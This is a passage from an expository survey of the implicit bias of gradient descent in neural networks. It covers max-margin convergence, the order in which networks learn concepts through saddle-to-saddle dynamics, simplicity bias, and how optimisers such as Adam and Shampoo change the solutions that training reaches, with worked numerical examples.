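When the weights start large, the network reaches the same minimum-norm solution as the plain linear model. A change of Δ in u changes u² by 2uΔ + Δ². When u starts at 10, a tiny Δ is enough to fit the data, so the Δ² term is negligible and the output is almost a linear function of the changes. This is lazy training, as in the very wide networks of the previous section. When u starts at 0.01, it has to grow many times over, so the linear approximation fails. The weights that help most then grow fastest.

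Researchers call the second case feature learning because training changes what the hidden units represent. For the training input (1, 2), the activities of the two hidden units with weights u₁ and u₂ go from (10, 20) to (10.03, 20.1) in the lazy case. With the smallest starting weights, they go from (0.01, 0.02) to about (0.13, 3.16). The second unit was twice as active as the first and is now 25 times as active, so the network has learned to represent mainly the second input.

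The parameterisation, here u² − v² in place of w, determines which solution gradient descent tends towards from a small start, and the starting scale determines how close the network gets to that solution. In networks with ReLU units, however, small starts cause the early alignment that can leave the network stuck.

### The maximum margin in classification

In classification, the weights usually have no finite end point. Suppose there are two examples, the input (1, 2) in class + and the input (−3, 0) in class −, and the model predicts + whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. A suitable loss is

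L(w) = exp(−(w₁ + 2w₂)) + exp(−3w₁)

Many directions of w classify both examples correctly. Once w points in one of them, scaling it up always lowers the loss further, as in the XOR runs with cross-entropy, so only its direction can converge.

It converges to the direction with the largest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example:

margin(w) = min over i of yᵢ(w · xᵢ)/‖w‖

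where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, trace this result to two papers from 2018, one by Daniel Soudry and colleagues and the other by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky. It holds for linear models, for data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, and for losses with an exponential tail, including cross-entropy. In the example, the best direction is (1, 1), which puts both inputs 2.12 from the boundary. The direction (1, 2) would leave the second input only 1.34 away.

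Because the loss falls exponentially as the score yᵢ(w · xᵢ) rises, the example with the lowest score dominates the gradient. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the loss on the first is e² ≈ 7.4 times the loss on the second, and this ratio grows as w gets longer unless the two scores stay close. Gradient descent therefore keeps turning w so that the boundary moves away from whichever example is closest to it. The starting weights don't affect the final direction of w, because their contribution stays finite while the length of w grows without limit.

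Language models differ from this setting because the same context can precede different words. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) keeps the representation of each context fixed and trains only the final linear layer. As in classification, the weights must keep growing to push the probability of words that never follow a context toward zero. Among words that do follow it, the differences between scores settle at finite values. If one word follows three times as often as another, its score ends up higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. This result requires the data to satisfy a separability condition, and only the part of the weights that affects those differences settles at finite values.

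### What changes with ReLU units

A ReLU unit receives gradients only from the examples that switch it on, and this set can change during training. Lai and colleagues describe two contrasting earlier results. Etienne Boursier and colleagues found in 2022 that a two-layer ReLU network reaches the minimum-norm solution when the training inputs are at exact right angles to each other. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2021 that no such rule holds in general, even for a single ReLU unit. Their counterexample uses only three training examples in three dimensions.

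Typical data with many dimensions fall in between, since random inputs with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Lai and colleagues analysed one ReLU unit trained with squared error and finite steps. The unit cannot output negative numbers, so the best it can do for an example with a negative target is to output zero. From a small start at which every example switches the unit on, training goes as follows:

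1. The first step moves the weights towards the inputs with positive targets and away from the inputs with negative targets.
2. The examples with negative targets switch the unit off and eventually stay that way, so they stop contributing to the gradient.
3. The rest of training reaches the same solution as linear regression on the positive examples alone, starting from the weights after the first step.

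The push from the negative examples in the first step permanently affects the weights, so they end up close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. Their distance from it is proportional to √(n₋/D), where n₋ is the number of examples with negative targets and D is the total variance of the inputs. The distance is zero if all targets are positive. If every input dimension has the same variance, quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the distance. The theory applies only if the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples.

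With a second unit that subtracts from the output, one unit fits the positive targets and the other fits the negative ones. The assumption about the start matters because when the single unit was off for a positive example at the start of a simulation, it stayed off for that example and the search ended in a local minimum.

### Why language models represent concepts as directions

The maximum-margin bias may explain why a concept such as gender lies along a single direction in a language model. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of such a model. It turns a context x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every possible next word y, and scores each word by f(x) · g(y). The ratio of two probabilities then depends only on the difference between the word vectors:

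P(queen | x) / P(king | x) = exp(f(x) · [g(queen) − g(king)])

In this simplified world, every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open.

If a context fixes the concept "female" as yes, "king" should get a probability near zero, so the exponent must be large. If the context fixes it as no, the exponent must be far below zero. Learning the difference g(queen) − g(king) is therefore a classification problem, in which the difference has to separate two context vectors. The difference g(woman) − g(man) has to separate the same two vectors. Suppose the "female" context has the vector (1, 2) and the "male" context has (−3, 0), as in the margin calculation. Gradient descent then turns both differences towards (1, 1). Many directions separate the two contexts, so without the implicit bias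 each pair of words could have kept a different one.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for gradient descent with fixed context vectors and an exponential loss. They also prove that if the context vectors are trained too, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between the two contexts ends up along the same direction as the word differences. That would help explain why a direction found by comparing words can also steer a model's activity.

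A second argument doesn't depend on the training method. Suppose the ratio of female to male probability is the same for every pair of words and in every context that leaves gender open. Then all the word differences have the same dot product with each of those context vectors, so they are parallel within the space those vectors span. Jiang and colleagues consider this condition too strict for real language, so they turned to implicit bias.

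In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the word differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. Adam produced a similar pattern. In LLaMA-2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was compared with 27 concept directions from word pairs. It aligned best with the directions for similar concepts, but far less closely than in the simulations.

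The LLaMA-2 result is weaker evidence for implicit bias than it looks. A model that predicts French words after French sentences must have a positive dot product between the two differences, however it was trained, so some alignment follows from a good fit alone. The theorem also covers only one concept at a time and treats every context vector as a free variable, much as the simplified model of neural collapse does. It therefore doesn't explain how earlier layers come to represent concepts, and it doesn't cover concepts that are not yes-or-no, such as the days of the week. It does provide a mechanism by which gradient descent could make separate word pairs share a direction when the loss doesn't require it.

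### How training time selects a representation

The length of training can also affect which representation a network learns. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) studies contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by having to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different representations to different images.

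They consider three simple alterations: shifts that wrap around the edges of the image, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes fine detail. They also assume that the statistics of the images are the same at every position. Under these assumptions, an optimal representation measures how strongly certain spatial frequencies (stripe patterns of a given width and orientation) occur in the image, and scales these measurements to have equal variance. If the network outputs K numbers, any set of K frequencies that survive the blur is equally good. With 100 available frequencies and 32 outputs, there are more than 10²⁶ optimal sets, and the loss does not favour those that are more useful for recognising objects.

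In experiments on CIFAR-10, the network learned higher frequencies the longer it trained. A simple classifier that used the network's representation to recognise objects was most accurate after about 100 passes through the data. After that, its accuracy fell even though the contrastive loss kept falling, so the lowest loss did not give the most useful representation. The experiment doesn't match the theorem exactly, because it used ordinary crops, and different frequencies are not equally good for those. Part of the shift to higher frequencies may therefore be ordinary progress towards a lower loss.

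The scale of the starting weights also mattered here. Many combinations of first-layer filters and last-layer weights can produce the same representation. When the last layer started with large random weights, gradient descent barely changed them and lowered the loss by changing the filters. A last layer that barely changes can still determine which filters the first layer learns. Torralba and Weiss prove that if the last layer is frozen at a random rotation, with as many filters as outputs, the loss can reach its minimum only if every filter is a pure stripe pattern.

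### Do flat minima generalise better?

A popular description of implicit bias is that training favours flat minima, where the loss curves only gently, and that networks at these minima do better on new data. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima have this advantage because their weights need less precision, so the network can be described more briefly. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches tended to end at sharper minima and gave worse results on new data. Larger step sizes rule out sharper minima because of the stability limit.

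The main objection, which Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that rescaling a ReLU network changes its sharpness without changing its function. For example, at any minimum of the loss (aw − 1)² from the first section, the sharpness is 2(a² + w²). This equals 4 at a = w = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and w = 0.1, although both networks multiply their input by 1. Since they give the same output for every input, sharpness cannot determine how well they generalise.

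One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of each weight. By that measure both networks have a sharpness of 4. This removes the ambiguity, but when Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such measures on modern networks in 2023, they found that the measures predicted performance on new data poorly. Sharpness often correlated with the learning rate instead, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data that differed from the training data.

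The two-weight example has a similar problem without any rescaling. In the plain model, every solution has a sharpness of 5, so flatness cannot explain why gradient descent reaches (1, 2). In the squared model, the sharpness at a solution is 4w₁ + 16w₂, which ranges from 20 at (5, 0) to 40 at (0, 2.5). With small steps from small initial weights, gradient descent ends near the sharpest solution. With a step size of 0.06, it could settle only where w₁ is at least 1.67, which rules out the correct answer if the true rule is 2.5x₂.

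The best practical evidence that flatness helps networks generalise comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. It computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, and it improved accuracy on many image tasks. But it changes the whole path of training, so the improvement does not show that flatness was the cause. Flatness seems to be a useful sign of good generalisation in some settings but a poor general explanation for it.

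### Is gradient descent needed at all?

The volume hypothesis instead explains good performance on new data by proposing that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. If so, almost any method that fits the training data would generalise well. The most direct test is guess and check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the data.

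In the plain two-weight model, guess and check only enforces the equation. If we draw w₁ and w₂ from a standard normal distribution and keep the draws for which w₁ + 2w₂ is very close to 5, the accepted draws are centred on (1, 2), but they are spread along the line of solutions exactly as widely as before the check. In the squared model, with u₁ and u₂ drawn in the same way, the accepted draws cluster near the two ends of the line. One weight is below 0.1 in about a fifth of them, compared with 5% in the plain model. The parameterisation can therefore favour sparse solutions without gradient descent, though less strongly than gradient descent does when it starts from small values.

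Experiments on larger networks have given conflicting results. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well as gradient descent and improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein later pointed to confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

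Alexander and colleagues avoid such confounders by studying a problem simple enough to prove theorems about. A model must recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, optionally with an activation function between them, so it has a width and a depth like an ordinary network. They prove two contrasting results.

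As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights at random and ignoring the data. The product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent random entries, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix, just as in the plain two-weight model. The proof covers networks with no activation function and networks whose activation function satisfies f(−z) = −f(z), such as tanh. Earlier work had already proved that gradient descent recovers the matrix at any width in one of these cases, a two-layer network with no activation function and small enough initial weights. According to Alexander and colleagues, this is the first proven case in which gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation.

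If the hidden matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, the probability that guess and check fails shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. This is because a product of many random matrices is also very close to a matrix of rank one, so nearly all the weights that fit the measurements give the right answer. This proof needs stronger assumptions, including no activation function and a rescaling that keeps the size of the product fixed.

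The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. Nine numbers determine such a matrix, so 15 measurements are enough for a method that favours low rank, but not for one that treats all 25 entries as independent. As predicted, guess and check did worse as networks got wider and better as they got deeper. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested with tanh or no activation function, but less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

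These results make a general answer in either direction unlikely, since both outcomes occur even in this simple model. They match Peleg and Hein's findings on width but not on depth. In Peleg and Hein's tests, increasing depth made both methods worse, possibly because of confounding factors. The theorems are also of little use for networks of ordinary size, because they contain unknown constants and hold only when the width or depth is large enough. Alexander and colleagues could not test standard ReLU units, because guess and check needed too many draws to find weights that fit the data.

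## The order in which concepts are learned

When gradient descent starts from small weights, the weights that reduce the error most grow fastest. This affects the order in which a network learns concepts. The order matters because the finished network will lack any concept it has not learned when training stops.

The best-understood example comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network learns which properties belong to which living things. A slightly enlarged version of their data looks like this:

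| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item switches on its own input unit, and the network has to output that item's column. The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same outputs, but the extra layer changes how the network learns.

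Singular value decomposition, the factorisation that Muon applies to its updates, splits the table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a number for each item, a number for each property, and a strength s, called its singular value.

| Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | What it separates | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | nothing: it holds what all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
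| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | animals from plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | canary from salmon | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | oak from rose | 1 |

The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the finer ones because it involves all four items and six of the seven properties in the table, whereas canary and salmon differ only in flying and swimming. Saxe and colleagues also generated larger datasets by letting properties mutate along the branches of an evolutionary tree, and the broader distinctions were stronger there too. But if categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, are unusually different from each other, their distinctions can be the strongest.

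### How fast a distinction grows

Let a be the amount of one distinction that W₂W₁ contains, from 0 when it is absent to s when the network has learned it fully. If the first layer has weight p along the distinction and the second has weight q, then a = pq and the loss for this distinction is ½(s − pq)². The slope for each weight contains the other weight:

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

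Here τ is a unit of time that gets longer as the learning rate gets smaller. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The growth of a is proportional to a itself, so it is slow at first, then rapid, and slow again near s. With a starting value of a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and the distinction is half learned at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). For a₀ = 0.001, that is about 1.04τ for a distinction of strength 4 and about 3.45τ for one of strength 1.

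A network with a single layer instead follows τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the amount of a distinction learned so far. The growth rate isn't multiplied by b, so every distinction approaches its full strength at the same relative rate and is half learned after about 0.69τ.

| Time | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1.3% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
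| 2τ | over 99.9% | 5% | 86% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ/s regardless of the starting value a₀, but a smaller a₀ makes the rise begin later. When a₀ is very small, the network therefore seems to learn a distinction suddenly after a long period without progress.

In noisy data, strength can also determine whether a network learns a category at all. Saxe and colleagues hid categories in tables of random properties and found a threshold of strength below which the network cannot tell a category from chance patterns. Suppose a category's typical properties occur in 60% of its members, while the background rate is 20%. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category with 40 items and 40 typical properties is just above the threshold, and one with 30 of each is below it.

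### Salmon that fly

The hidden representations develop in the same order. An item's coordinate along a distinction is √a times its entry in the pattern, so two items have nearly the same hidden activity until a distinction that separates them has grown. In the seven-property example with a₀ = 0.001, the canary's hidden activity at 2.6τ is 1.26 away from the oak's but only 0.55 away from the salmon's. At the end of training the distances are 1.65 and 1.41. A concept direction for "animal" therefore forms before one that separates the canary from the salmon.

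In between, the network makes mistakes that no training example supports. Number the patterns in the order of the table. The network's output for "a salmon flies" is then

0.25·a₁/s₁ + 0.25·a₂/s₂ − 0.5·a₃/s₃

A quarter of the living things can fly, as can half of the animals. When the network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, its output for flying is close to 0.5 for any animal. With the values above, the output for the salmon rises from almost zero to 0.38 at about 2.6τ and then falls back, although the total error falls throughout. This mistake doesn't occur in a one-layer network that starts from zero, because its three terms grow in proportion and always cancel. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes to young children's belief that worms have bones.

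The formula assumes small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs and a linear network. Saxe and colleagues point to an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network that learned to separate animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The resemblance to the linear network is encouraging, but it rests on a comparison of pictures and doesn't prove that the formula holds for nonlinear networks.

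### Plateaus as visits to saddle points

If the initial weights are small enough, the squared error in the seven-property example falls in steps. It starts at 12, the number of ones in the table, and levels off near 5 and again near 2 before reaching zero. Learning a pattern reduces the error by s², which is 7 for the common pattern, 3 for the animal–plant distinction and 1 for each of the two finer distinctions. Those two are learned at the same time.

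During each pause, the network is near a saddle point. The patterns it has learned have no error left, and the others have p and q close to zero, so every slope is nearly zero. As with the loss (aw − 1)² from the first section, the network moves away from the saddle point by raising both weights of a missing pattern together. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The saddle points that delay gradient descent also mark stages at which the network has learned only some of the concepts.

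The formula for a(t) assumes that the weights already point along the patterns in the data. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed a network whose first layer starts in random directions. Its directions line up with those of the data while the loss is still flat, and the strengths grow only afterwards, largest first. A network can therefore be changing internally while its loss curve is flat. It can also learn in stages while the curve falls smoothly, because the separate steps merge into a continuous descent when the number of patterns grows with the size of the network.

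### Which feature comes next

In the table of living things, learning one pattern leaves the errors on the others unchanged. In general, though, each new feature a network learns changes the errors that remain. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe training from small initial weights as alternating between two processes.

At any time some hidden units are active, and the rest are dormant, with weights near zero. During a plateau the active units have settled, and each dormant unit responds to the remaining error r(x) = y(x) − f(x). Kunin and colleagues measure how well a unit matches this error by its utility,

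U(θ) = average over x of f_θ(x) · r(x)

where f_θ is the output of a unit with weights θ. As in early alignment, a dormant unit first turns, here towards a direction of higher utility. How fast it then grows depends on its utility, and the unit whose accumulated utility first reaches a threshold becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the next round begins.

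A diagonal linear network with three inputs of variance 1 shows why the remaining error matters. The inputs x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, and x₃ is independent of both. The target is y = x₁ + 0.6x₃, so the averages of x₁y, x₂y and x₃y are 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The network starts to use x₁ first, which leaves an error of 0.6x₃ that is uncorrelated with x₂. If x₁ reaches the threshold at time 1, x₂ stops 80% of the way there, and x₃ reaches it at time 1.67. The network never uses x₂, even though x₂ alone predicts y better than x₃ alone does.

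For diagonal linear networks, Kunin and colleagues prove that this description becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero and the steps become infinitely small, but there is no general proof. They also apply the description to networks with squared activations that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number. These networks represent numbers by waves of different frequencies, and the description predicts that they learn the waves in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

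### ReLU units, convolutions and attention

Similar plateaus appear in many architectures, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a common explanation. Any stationary point of a narrow network can be turned into a stationary point of a wider one by adding a unit with zero weights, or by copying a unit and dividing its output weight between the copies. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time.

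In staged learning, the network passes close to the best solution with one effective unit, then close to a solution with two, and so on. What counts as a unit depends on the architecture. An extra unit can add a kink to the function in a ReLU network, and it raises the function's rank by one in a linear network. In a convolutional network, a unit is a kernel (a small filter that slides across the image), and in a transformer it is an attention head.

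The plateaus have different causes in different networks. In a linear network, all units grow together along the strongest direction in the data. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, each unit's growth resembles dv/dt = v², so a small lead becomes a large one. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both had grown in proportion to their size, the second would have reached 0.9.

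Zhang and colleagues derived predictions from this difference and confirmed them in simulations. Making all the strengths in the data equal left a linear network with only its first plateau, but only shortened the plateaus of linear self-attention. Adding attention heads also shortened them, because the largest starting values were then closer together. Widening a linear network had little effect on its plateaus.

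Some networks don't learn in stages. If a network starts with large random weights, it is far from any arrangement in which several units act as one, so its loss falls smoothly. Two-layer tanh networks probably don't learn in stages either. Their units line up early in training, but tanh units whose weights point the same way and differ in size are not equivalent to a single unit, so nothing steers the network towards the next saddle point. A network that does reach a stage may never leave it, as happened with the three points in a V. Zhang and colleagues analysed how the weights move during training only for two-layer networks, and their extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

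### Noise and depth

Most of this theory assumes infinitely small steps on the full training set. The noise from small batches could push the weights out of a saddle point earlier or in a different direction. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise mostly changes the timing of learning. In a linear network with six layers, stochastic gradient descent learned five patterns in the same order as gradient descent, strongest first, but took longer. The noise along each pattern peaks before the network has fully learned that pattern, then dies away if the labels are exact. Their derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the data, but experiments that did not impose these conditions agreed qualitatively. The choice of optimiser may matter more than the noise, since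 Muon gives strong and weak directions equal weight in each update.

For deep networks with smooth activation functions, Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts. Suppose the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at a scale of 1. The length of the plateau then depends on r rather than on the total number of layers, apart from constant factors:

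| Layers with a small start | Plateau grows like | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These times leave out the constants and are in units of 1/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector you get by averaging y·x over the data. A strong linear correlation between input and target therefore shortens the plateau. For a parity of two or more inputs, Γ is zero and the theory doesn't apply.

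Rawal and DeWeese also found that if the network has a single output, several features of the target leave the first saddle point together, in proportions that the target and the input statistics fix in advance. This seems to contradict the staged picture, but the linear theory gives the same result. With one output, the table of living things has only one row, and therefore only one pattern. Several outputs give the data several patterns, so the features can separate at the start. Rawal and DeWeese's theory covers only the first escape, so it doesn't exclude later stages.

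The situation is similar for deep ReLU networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that along the fastest way out of the first saddle point, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, this direction is at least twice as strong as any other. They suggest, but did not prove, that such networks go on to visit a series of saddle points.

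A conjecture from 2023 concerns targets whose parts build on one another. Compare two targets for inputs of +1 and −1:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

x₁x₂x₃

In the first target, each term adds one new input to those before it, so a network that has found x₁ can reduce its error by finding x₂ next. The second target is a parity, so finding only some of its inputs doesn't reduce the error. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap as the largest number of new inputs that a network must find at once. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d² for a leap of 1 or 2, and as d to the power of the leap for larger leaps. For 100 inputs, that gives about 10,000 for the first target and a million for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They proved a version of the conjecture for one class of functions, using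 two-layer networks and a modified training method. If the conjecture holds, a network can learn a complicated concept quickly when simpler parts of it are useful on their own.

### Broad and fine distinctions in language

Language models learn from text, which can be used to build a table similar to the table of properties. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) build a table of which words can follow which contexts. If the vocabulary has four words and a context allows two of them, those two get an entry of 0.5 and the other two get −0.5. Words that follow the same contexts get similar rows. As with the table of properties, decomposing this table gives patterns, which can separate animals from plants or verbs from nouns.

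A two-layer transformer trained on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …" distinguished animal contexts from plant contexts after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between passes 40 and 200. In another experiment, the data had two common classes and two rare ones. The model separated the common classes first and was slow to recognise the rare ones, so a model can learn a concept late simply because few examples contain it.

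The theory behind this result relies on simplifying assumptions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive the order, with learning time proportional to 1/s, for squared error and freely adjustable context vectors, a simplification also used in the model of neural collapse. Language models use cross-entropy, where the patterns affect each other's growth. Other parts of their analysis also require the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, which is rarely true in practice.

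In simplified versions of two text collections, single patterns often didn't correspond to concepts that a person would recognise. Recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and proper names, appeared only when Zhao and Thrampoulidis combined the signs of five to seven patterns. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2, but they examined the model only after training, so this isn't evidence about the order in which it learned them.

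Word vectors fit the linear theory more closely, because older methods for producing them amount to factorising a table of which words occur together. According to Martin and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Dhruva Karkada and colleagues derived the same early alignment of directions for symmetric matrix factorisation, in which both factors are the same matrix.

### Simplicity bias and its costs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions, and many researchers credit it for the good performance of large networks on new data. The theories above make the idea more precise, but they don't all define "simple" the same way. In the table of living things, each distinction needs one hidden unit, and the network learns the animal–plant distinction early because it explains more of the data, not because it is simpler. For Zhang and colleagues, a solution is simple if it needs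 few effective units. Ranking by how much of the data is explained often gives the same order as ranking by the number of effective units, but this isn't guaranteed.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that the bias can be extreme. They used a third definition of simplicity, under which a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify with it. In one dataset, every coordinate predicts the class perfectly. The first coordinate needs only a single straight cut, while each of the others needs four pieces because the classes alternate in five bands along it.

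Shuffling one group of coordinates among the examples, while leaving the rest alone, shows whether a trained network used that group. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The result was the same with images that had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

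The order of learning may explain why the network relies mainly on the simple coordinate. Shah and colleagues prove the effect for a three-band version of the data, in which one class lies at 0 along the complex coordinate and the other at −1 and 1. If the two outer bands are equally common, the product of the label and the complex coordinate averages zero, so at first only the simple coordinate has a useful slope. Once the network fits the labels using the simple coordinate, little error remains to drive learning of the complex one.

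When a network relies on one simple feature, a change in that feature, such as a new background in a set of photographs, can ruin its predictions even if the object is clearly visible. Small deliberate changes to the input are also more likely to fool the network, because an attacker has to alter only one feature.

Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple coordinate so that it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while every complex coordinate still predicted all of them. The networks did not use the complex features and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. With the simple coordinate removed, they reached 100%.

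The explanation by remaining error doesn't easily account for the last result. Under that explanation, the examples that the noisy coordinate got wrong should have made a complex feature grow next. The networks did fit most of these examples, reaching 98% to 99.9% training accuracy, but apparently by memorising them one by one. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs removed the bias. Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to have one very simple feature, and they only conjecture that the same happens widely in natural data.

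A preference for simple functions can also arise without stages of learning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes two such explanations. In the first, which is close to the volume hypothesis, the architecture favours simple functions, and stochastic gradient descent tends to find the functions most common among weights that fit the data. The second applies to very wide networks in lazy training. The kernel at the start of training determines which functions these networks learn most easily, and for common architectures those functions are simple.

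## How the search method changes the representation

The theory of staged learning mostly describes plain gradient descent, but developers train most large networks with other update rules. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that the update rule affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. If a loss is convex and has a single minimum, every optimiser that works reaches that minimum, so only speed is worth comparing. The loss of a neural network has many minima, and different rules can lead to different ones.

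We can see this in the earlier problem with two weights, where every solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the only training example. Suppose three searches start with both weights at 0.0001 and take very small steps.

| Size of the step for each weight | Final (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to its slope (gradient descent) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| the same for every weight | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
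| proportional to its slope times its own size | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.016 |

All three searches fit the example exactly. The second rule is Adam without its running averages. It uses only the sign of each slope, so the two weights grow at the same rate even though the slope for w₂ is twice as steep.

Pascanu and colleagues discuss rules like the third as a way to get sparse networks. Small weights barely move under such a rule, so training is slower, but most weights stay close to zero and one can delete them afterwards. Writing each weight as a square leads to the same solution, as an earlier section showed. Pascanu and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own position, since one could change the parameterisation instead of the optimiser. They reply that the architecture of a large pretrained model is fixed, but one can still choose the update rule for further training.

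The argument also applies to claims about what an architecture can compute. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can in theory carry out any computation. But gradient descent may still fail to reach some of the necessary weights, because the gradient almost vanishes along the way.

### Forgetting and the dimension of the representation

Pascanu and colleagues tested their idea with Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, whereas Shampoo also takes account of how the slopes of different weights vary together. For a weight matrix W with gradient G, it keeps running sums of GGᵀ and GᵀG, here called P and Q, and updates

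W ← W − η P^(−1/4) G Q^(−1/4)

Gradient descent updates each weight as if the others were fixed. When several directions would each reduce the loss, it moves along all of them, overshoots and then needs further steps to correct the error. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that this wasted movement spreads the representation over more dimensions than the task needs, and that the Shampoo optimizer avoids some of the wasted movement.

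Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on three tasks, one after another. Each task used pictures of handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. They started SGD (stochastic gradient descent), AdamW and Shampoo from the same weights, tuned the settings for each separately, and used the test error to decide when to stop training on a task. Over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy on the three tasks after the third. They attribute this to less forgetting of the earlier tasks.

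The hidden activity of the Shampoo networks also had a lower effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation. If direction i carries a share qᵢ, a common formula is

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38.

In a second test, a network trained on only the digits 0 and 1, then only 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it finished accurate only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its hidden activations for different digits were less alike.

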